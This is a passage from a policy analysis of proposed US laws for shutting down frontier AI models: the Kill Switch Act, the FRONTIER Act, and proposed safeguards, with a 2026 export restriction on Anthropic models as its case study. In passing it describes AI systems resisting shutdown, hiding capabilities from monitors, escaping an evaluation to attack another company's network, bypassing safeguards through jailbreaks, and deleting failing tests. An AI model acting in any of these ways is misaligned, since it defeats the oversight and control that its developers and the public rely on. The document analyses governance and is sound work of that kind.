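The two computing thresholds would catch similar models at recent prices. Suppose an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then cost:

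10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup>) × $2 ≈ $139 million

If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost about $69 million, and the Kill Switch Act would no longer cover the model unless officials changed the definition. The bill would require Homeland Security to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and the department could widen or narrow them. The FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise its thresholds, after public comment and with at least 180 days' notice. They could therefore exempt developers just above the current thresholds but not extend the law to those below.

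### Homeland Security's shutdown power

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident has occurred". This means that, outside structured testing, an AI system has done one of four things:

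- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these requires no harm, so it arguably covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a model over one deleted test, but could order a milder measure.

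Requiring that an incident has already happened limits the Secretary's discretion, but it also makes the bill a poor fit for the cases that inspired it. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and that the bill addresses both that problem and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But Amazon's researchers apparently found the Fable bypass by testing the model, and no public account describes a real attack that used it. OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, so the company could argue that this was also structured testing. Homeland Security could reasonably answer that an attack on another company's network is no longer a test.

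The bill's power to issue orders depends on an actual incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, described it as empowering the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill mentions "credible risk" only where it describes the shutdown tools that companies might have to build.

A company would get no notice or hearing before an order. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress but need not give the company written reasons. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. It can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order stays in force meanwhile and has no expiry date.

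Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. As in export law, a company would get a hearing before a fine but not before a restriction. The bill provides stronger court review than export law because it doesn't exempt the Secretary's orders from the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge could presumably ask whether the evidence supported an order.

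### How Commerce could suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is much more detailed. It covers any model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, whatever the size of its developer, and works in stages:

1. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
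2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. He has to hand over all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. He must publish it, though he can redact secrets. It lapses after 90 days.
4. He can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, if he makes a new finding each time on the facts as they then stand.

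Every order must also include criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift an order, or part of one, when the developer meets those criteria or the danger has passed. Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained no such criteria.

The hearing would have limited independence, because the Secretary would be reviewing his own order, perhaps through a hearing officer he had chosen. His duty to hand over information has no express exception for classified material. The lack of an exception helps the developer, but it could make the Secretary reluctant to act on a tip from an informant.

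The biggest weakness is that a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. The June export order lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended without any judge having the power to review it. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, apparently no court could review it afterwards.

The bill does preserve claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. This exception might not cover a developer's claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. The developer could argue under *Webster v. Doe* that Congress did not bar constitutional claims clearly enough, and the government would respond that it did.

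After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Congress removed this ordinary review from export control.

Anyone who disobeys an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Wilful violation would be a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

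### What makes a risk imminent

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

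These numbers are fairly clear, but the word "imminent" adds less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm would come in ten years, so on a literal reading almost any catastrophic risk is imminent. A judge might instead give the word its everyday meaning. The sponsors could settle this by requiring that the harm, not just the risk, be expected soon.

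The definition also leaves room for the argument Anthropic made in June, that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival model's answers don't count under that exclusion. Anthropic could still argue that help from a rival model is "publicly available" under the main definition, which has no such qualification.

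### Would the bill have stopped the June order?

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that bypassed the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so Commerce could still send an "is informed" letter even when Homeland Security lacked the power to act.

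Whether the clause applies depends on the reason for a restriction. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence use, which is not necessarily the same as a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If Commerce sent the same letter after the bill became law, it would probably argue that the clause didn't apply. Anthropic could point to the broader public defence of the order, in which David Sacks described the hacking abilities that a failed safeguard might expose. The bill would help Anthropic by covering restrictions that rest only "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but the court would still have to determine officials' actual reasons.

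### Licensed verifiers and acceptable risk

Outside emergencies, the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on inspection. The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license "independent verification organizations". Each very large developer would have to hire one of these verifiers, give it unredacted records and receive a report at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

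Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. One simple way to compare them is to multiply the loss by its probability:

0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The model passes on this calculation. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 200 chance from a 1 in 50 chance for a new kind of disaster, so the result depends heavily on the verifier's judgement. The bill also doesn't specify whether a developer's own profits count as benefits. It requires verifiers to consider the probability and size of each benefit and loss, but doesn't specify whether they have to multiply the two.

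An unfavorable report would not by itself block a release. The developer must say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier must say whether that is enough. The under secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances, which the bill leaves her to define.

The under secretary would also have considerable power over the verifiers. She would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. This would discourage verifiers from being lenient towards the developers that pay them, but it would also give them a reason to adopt her view of risk.

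The Secretary can suspend a model without consulting a verifier. The under secretary can require a new assessment of a very large developer at any time, so officials could quickly have someone outside the government test a claimed flaw. Requiring such a test before a final order would add the independent check that the bill otherwise lacks.

| Requirement | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
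|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Clear, but only after an incident | Clear, even before any harm |
| Published standard | Four kinds of incident, one of them very broad | Numerical harm thresholds, but a loose definition of "imminent" |
| Notice and hearing | No prior notice; a petition within 48 hours | Notice unless the danger leaves no time; a prompt hearing on request |
| Written reasons | Report to Congress only | Preliminary basis at once, full reasons in a final order |
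| Independently checked evidence | Not required | Possible through a verifier, but optional |
| Equal treatment | No provision | No provision, but published final orders allow some comparison |
| Proportion and time limit | Action must be proportionate; no end date | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | None until a final order, then a district court |

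### A report that nobody has checked

Suppose a researcher sends officials a convincing report that a released model will help amateurs write software that could disable hospital networks. Nobody has repeated the researcher's test, and no attack has taken place.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would probably have to wait before issuing an order. The Secretary might argue that a model that helps an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the only known example comes from a test. The argument would be stronger if a criminal later used the model against a hospital. The Secretary could then issue an order with no end date, and the company could ask the Secretary to withdraw it or petition the D.C. Circuit.

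Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on the report the same day. He would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore her advice. He would need to conclude, at least provisionally, that an attack on hospitals might seriously injure more than 50 people, and that the model's help was not publicly available. He could suspend the model entirely or only restrict its use for hacking.

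If the developer asked for a hearing on day 1, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31. The developer could also ask him to lift the order, and he would have to answer within 14 days. If other researchers failed to reproduce the test result, he would have little basis for continuing the order. If he still issued a final order on day 31, the developer could go to court that day, and the order would run until day 121 unless he renewed it or a judge stopped it.

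The Kill Switch Act therefore gives officials too little power in this case. The FRONTIER Act lets them act quickly but delays court review for about a month, which is a long time to keep a model off the market over a report that specialists might be able to check within days.

### The override of state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

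On 19 November, Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, announced that it would switch to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had still not appeared, so other parts of the bill might change.

California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. The federal deadline would presumably replace California's, but a state that required a report within 24 hours could keep its law. The outcome is less clear for a state law with a slower deadline but larger fines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a law is more protective. Unless the new text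 names someone, judges would have to decide case by case.

### A bill that makes evaluation compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Officials could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that deployed without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

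The bill would turn the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 into a legal duty. It requires developers to take part in the programme but doesn't set a test that a model must pass. A developer could argue that once it has cooperated, it may release a model even if the results are poor. Officials could reply that participation isn't complete until they finish testing, which would let them delay a release without refusing it. A deadline for finishing each evaluation would remove most of that discretion.

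### Support, opposition and prospects

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, says it will give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but he also wanted some flaws fixed.

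Most public criticism has been about overriding state law, not about the emergency power. Unions and advocacy groups attacked the broader override in the June draft that the bill grew out of. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, as opposing any attempt to "tie the hands of states". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the Kill Switch Act, also objected to that draft.

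The technology industry wants one national standard instead. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for this on 1 December and said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The change to a federal floor therefore makes the bill less attractive to companies that hoped it would replace state rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no known public position on either House bill.

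TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the more practical objection that shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act could disrupt businesses that depend on a model. The bill directs Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules on shutdown tools, and suggests moving users to a backup or an older version. It does not expressly require the Secretary to consider other customers before issuing an order.

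Neither bill has advanced far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote on the act and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte later hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Kill Switch Act gained at least ten more cosponsors by 5 October, nine of them Democrats, but PolicyRisk's *HR9917* records no vote on it.

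All three bills will expire on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it passes them first. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new House, which Democrats will control. At the panel on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal movement, but neither the privacy advocate Alan Butler nor the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

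## Which safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

If Congress passes a law on AI shutdowns, it will also have to decide how tightly to limit the officials who use it. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would switch off and when it would be justified. Scholars, think tanks and AI developers have proposed at least ten safeguards. All have some value, but probably only two or three would have changed what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

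Rasser has one of the most complete plans. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews frontier models for 30 days before release, and a separate, narrow power to restrict a model in an emergency. He argues that officials would have to rely on export law again if they lacked that power, and that they could use it to act on claims nobody had checked if there were no agency.

Another detailed plan comes from Anthropic, which has a large stake in the outcome. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the government oversee frontier models much as it oversees aircraft, and block those that fail safety tests. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework and promised substantial money to support its proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to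 lock in its own dominance. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models two days later. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days before Anthropic's. Under that plan, an evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Published thresholds

Anthropic's framework would cover developers whose models need more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer can check these numbers itself to see whether the law applies, but it can't look up which test result would get its model blocked. That depends on a finding of "significant risk" of catastrophic harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research that makes the other three worse, and there is no published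 threshold for how much risk is significant.

Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, suggests a standard system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the public catalogue of software flaws. Those flaws usually also get a severity score from 0 to 10. If jailbreaks had such scores, officials could announce that they would consider restricting a model only at 9 or above, and a developer could dispute the score. Jailbreaks would be harder to score than ordinary software flaws, because the same trick may expose very little in one model and a great deal in another.

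The government could also publish how it chooses the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could now secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Officials could still favour a friendly organisation, but they would have to explain how it met the criteria.

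### Independent evidence and the burden of proof

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists wants outside experts to check this work. It suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

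These centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. Several work for the Defense Department, which has blacklisted Anthropic, so they might hesitate to contradict their main customer. Anthropic's plan has the opposite weakness, because a developer would hire its own evaluator and could choose a lenient one. The company suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. Random assignment seems the better protection, since neither side could pick the evaluator who checks its claims.

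Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout, so that no restriction could continue without an independently validated finding. Anthropic lists a stricter option, under which an agency could act only if a required report was missing, an evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough access, or a risk assessment or independent evaluation had found a significant risk. The agency could not act on its own view of a model's risk, and it would normally have to ask a court to impose the remedy.

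Amazon's report on Fable 5 would not have been enough under that option, so the proposal suits Anthropic. It would protect Anthropic's rivals equally, but officials might have to wait for an evaluator while a danger spread. Anthropic would allow measures against imminent catastrophic risks, but those measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

Maldonado would also require officials to show that people can't already get the same capability from an open-weight or foreign model. If they can, restricting an American model inconveniences its users without protecting anyone. But officials shouldn't apply this test too literally, because a small bypass that reveals nothing new may still show that a larger one is possible.

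### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser proposes a range of responses, according to how serious the problem is.

| What reviewers find | What officials could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and fixes |
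| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

This list alone would not have ended the June dispute. Anthropic's account of the bypass belongs in the first row, while Sacks's belongs in the third or fourth. Officials would have needed a reliable test to choose between the two accounts.

Maldonado proposes a procedure borrowed from software security, in which officials would tell the company about the flaw in confidence, give it a fixed period to patch its safeguards, and escalate only if that failed. She argues that the partial return of Mythos 5 proves narrower remedies were available. This is convincing for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use anyway, but less so for Fable 5. Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, and if he is right, officials could have escalated under her procedure too.

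### Secret evidence in court

Rasser calls for mandatory unclassified findings alongside classified risk assessments. In June, Commerce could have put the exact wording of the jailbreak in a classified annex and published the rest, including the type of flaw, how officials tested it and what would end the restriction. Officials might move awkward facts to the annex, but an independent reviewer with a security clearance could check whether the public version was a fair summary.

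Rasser, Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want courts to review restrictions, but they don't explain how a developer would answer evidence it cannot see. Lawyers with security clearances could read the evidence on the developer's behalf. Lawyers for Guantánamo Bay detainees have done this for years, although they have not been allowed to discuss the secret material with their clients.

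That limit would be a serious problem in a case about software, because a lawyer can see that a report is vague but may need one of the model's engineers to notice that the test was faulty. Courts could also let a few engineers with security clearances see the evidence. Anthropic probably had such engineers, since the Defense Department had already cleared the company for top-secret work.

### Limits on the agency and the law

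Rasser proposes conflict-of-interest rules, funding from Congress, fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, and a waiting period before they can work for the industry. Fixed terms are the least certain to work, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single director of a powerful agency at will. A president might therefore be able to fire the head of an AI agency for refusing to restrict a disfavoured company.

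The Center for American Progress also suggests perhaps letting Congress override a restriction. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to cancel an official's decision by a vote of one or both chambers alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress could instead make restrictions expire after, say, 90 days unless a new law extends them. The president could then no longer keep a restriction in place with a veto, but a justified restriction could end because Congress was busy or divided.

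Rasser would make the agency's authority expire unless Congress renewed it, after a review by the Government Accountability Office. Such a sunset clause forces legislators to look at how officials have used a power. But Congress sometimes lets useful programmes lapse, as it did in July 2023 with the federal programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists. If an AI law also lapsed, its safeguards would disappear while export control, which has no expiry date, remained.

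### Replaying the June order

In an emergency, Rasser's agency would have 72 hours to review a claim. It could then impose a temporary order, have the claim independently validated and publish a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed the deadline. Suppose this had been law in June and the agency had begun its review when Anthropic received Lutnick's letter.

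| Date | What happened | Under Rasser's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts off both models | The review begins, and both models stay online |
| 15 June | Both models remain offline | The review ends, and officials drop the claim or issue a temporary order |
| 26 June | Commerce lets trusted partners use Mythos 5 | Any temporary order could still be in force |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls | Any temporary order could still be in force |
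| 12 or 15 July | No controls in force | The written determination is due |

The last row has two dates because Rasser doesn't say whether the 30 days start with the review or with the order. The determination would have been due 12 or 15 days after Commerce lifted its controls, so the final deadline alone would not have shortened the 18-day order. It might have lengthened the order if officials had treated 30 days as the time they were entitled to take. A 14-day limit would have expired on 26 June, and officials would then have had to justify keeping Fable offline.

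The 72-hour review could have made a much bigger difference. If reviewers had found that the bypass gave attackers no meaningful help, Anthropic might not have had to shut off either model. If they had found that it did, officials could have restricted Fable on 15 June with better evidence. Reviewers would have had earlier work to build on, because the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

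Milder remedies would also have helped, whoever was right about Fable. If officials had treated Fable and Mythos 5 separately from the start, more than 100 organisations could have kept using Mythos 5 during the 14 days before Commerce restored their access.

Most of the other safeguards would have mattered less. Legion sued 11 days after the order, so court review would have helped only if a judge had ruled within a week. With a published threshold, Anthropic might have known before the launch what kind of bypass would be unacceptable, depending on how officials wrote the threshold. Congressional overrides and sunset clauses work over months or years.

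### What other regulators show

Mark and Scher consider drug approval, aircraft certification and nuclear licensing as possible models for regulating AI. Experience with these systems, and with the review of foreign investment, shows that several of the proposed safeguards are practical. It also shows failures that an AI agency could repeat.

The US Food and Drug Administration can stop a drug trial by telephone if it thinks patients face an unreasonable risk, but it must send the company a written explanation within 30 days. It can also stop part of a trial while letting the rest continue. Outside advice has been a weaker protection. In 2021, the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although its advisory committee had voted overwhelmingly that the evidence was inadequate. Drug approval, which Amodei says typically takes seven or eight years, is also far too slow to copy directly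 for AI.

Nuclear licensing shows that a regulator can let a company challenge the evidence for an emergency order early. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately, but the company can ask a hearing officer to suspend it by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion" or error. The main drawback of nuclear licensing is delay. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012.

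The commission has also demanded too much proof from itself. In late 2001, its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down, but managers let it run until February 2002. Workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had in effect wanted absolute proof of danger before acting, and that the cost to the owner had influenced them. A burden of proof on the government should therefore require good evidence rather than certainty.

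Aircraft regulators routinely use remedies short of a ban. The Federal Aviation Administration can order inspections, repairs or new instructions for pilots, and ground a type of aircraft only if these are not enough. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the agency ordered new instructions for pilots. It grounded the plane only after a second crash in March 2019 brought the total killed to 346. It had also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Officials overseeing AI can likewise choose a remedy that is too mild, especially if they depend on the developer's account of the problem.

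Officials already handle classified evidence under deadlines when they review foreign investments. CFIUS, the committee that ordered the wind-farm owner in *Ralls* to stop work, normally has 45 days to review a deal and 45 more to investigate it. The president then has 15 days to decide. But companies often withdraw and refile, which restarts the deadlines. Nippon Steel did this in September 2024 while trying to buy U.S. Steel, which pushed the decision past the presidential election. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump approved it in June, after the companies agreed to give the government a "golden share" with a veto over some business decisions. The deadlines limited delay but didn't keep politics or bargaining out of the result.

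### Is procedure too slow?

Mark and Scher support an approval system but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Rasser replies that a 72-hour review only has to check a specific claim against earlier test results, not evaluate a whole model. He notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already done more than 40 evaluations.

The centre has only about 30 staff, however, and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that it would need about $84 million a year to be properly equipped. Without that money, it could end up guessing to meet a 72-hour deadline. Some claims would also be much harder to check than a jailbreak, which a second tester can repeat in an afternoon. If a model reportedly hid its intentions once, the tester may not be able to reproduce that behaviour.

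Rasser's procedure also seems to leave a model online during the review, which gives attackers three more days if the danger is real. Congress could let officials suspend the dangerous function immediately, with the suspension ending after 72 hours unless reviewers confirmed the claim. In June, Anthropic would have lost the function for at most three days if the claim had been wrong. This would mostly solve the problem for models that run on a developer's own servers.

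This safeguard doesn't solve the problem for open-weight models. Maldonado points out that nobody can recall these models after release, so any required evaluation has to come before publication. The government then has to choose between delaying many harmless models and missing some dangerous ones.

### Would a new agency make things worse?

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that a government checkpoint for AI will become a political tool, whatever its founders intended. Officials might begin by asking a developer to prove its model has guardrails against cyberattacks, and later ask why its outputs contradict federal policy. He cites China, where algorithm registration began as a light requirement and became licensing. He would rather keep testing voluntary.

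Loesel wrote this in May 2026. A problem with his alternative appeared the next month, when Commerce restricted Fable even though Anthropic had let the government test it before release. Officials had leverage over developers even without a formal checkpoint, and its absence meant they used that leverage without a published standard.

Critics also distrust the people who want an agency. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* treats Amodei's plan as an attempt at regulatory capture, partly because the plan would restrict open-source models. Out of Control, a newsletter that opposes drug-style licensing, suggests in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* that the June order may even help Anthropic by setting a precedent for licences. But the article also calls the order far worse than such licensing and says Congress should set clear standards and transparent procedures. Anthropic's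 interest in licensing is a good reason to examine its thresholds and rules for evaluators closely, though it doesn't make the safeguards wrong.

A clear statute could make shutdowns easier to order. Commerce took a legal risk in June that an official with clear statutory power would not face. Half of US adults want AI development paused, according to a poll that Frazier cites, so an agency might also face public pressure to use its power. The safeguards, especially the independent test and the early expiry date, have to offset this. If Congress created the power but dropped those two safeguards to get the bill passed, developers might be worse off than they are now.

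An opinion article in CyberScoop makes a technical version of this objection, arguing that the shutdown controls the AI Kill Switch Act would require could give attackers a new target. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, and proposes compulsory security testing and clear liability rules instead. The concern is reasonable for a control that outsiders can trigger remotely, but weaker for hosted models, which their developers can already switch off, as Anthropic did within hours.

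### Can officials ignore the procedure?

In June, officials bypassed a procedure that the president had created by executive order ten days earlier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises them for using the "least answerable instrument" they had instead of the order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says they imposed the compulsory approval that the order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary programme. Officials would bypass a new agency too if Commerce could still send a letter whenever the agency's rules were inconvenient.

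The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* expects such improvised uses of export and procurement law to continue until Congress passes a proper framework. But a framework won't stop them unless it also limits the older powers. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its own emergency procedure exclusive. The Center for American Progress would go further by requiring disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". This requirement would be harder to evade, because officials could not avoid it by describing a catastrophic risk as a military-intelligence risk.

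Officials can also disobey a law outright. When the law that required TikTok's sale or removal took effect in January 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended that instruction several times. Safeguards that need an official's cooperation, such as a duty to publish reasons, are vulnerable to this. An automatic expiry date is less vulnerable because, once an order has lapsed, the company can put its model back online and prosecutors have no order to enforce.

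Of the ways to bypass safeguards, informal pressure is the hardest to prevent. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and there was no order that could expire or that a court could review. Congress could require officials to disclose within days any request to delay or limit a model, and to state that the developer may refuse. A developer might still comply out of fear, but its customers and competitors would at least know about the request.
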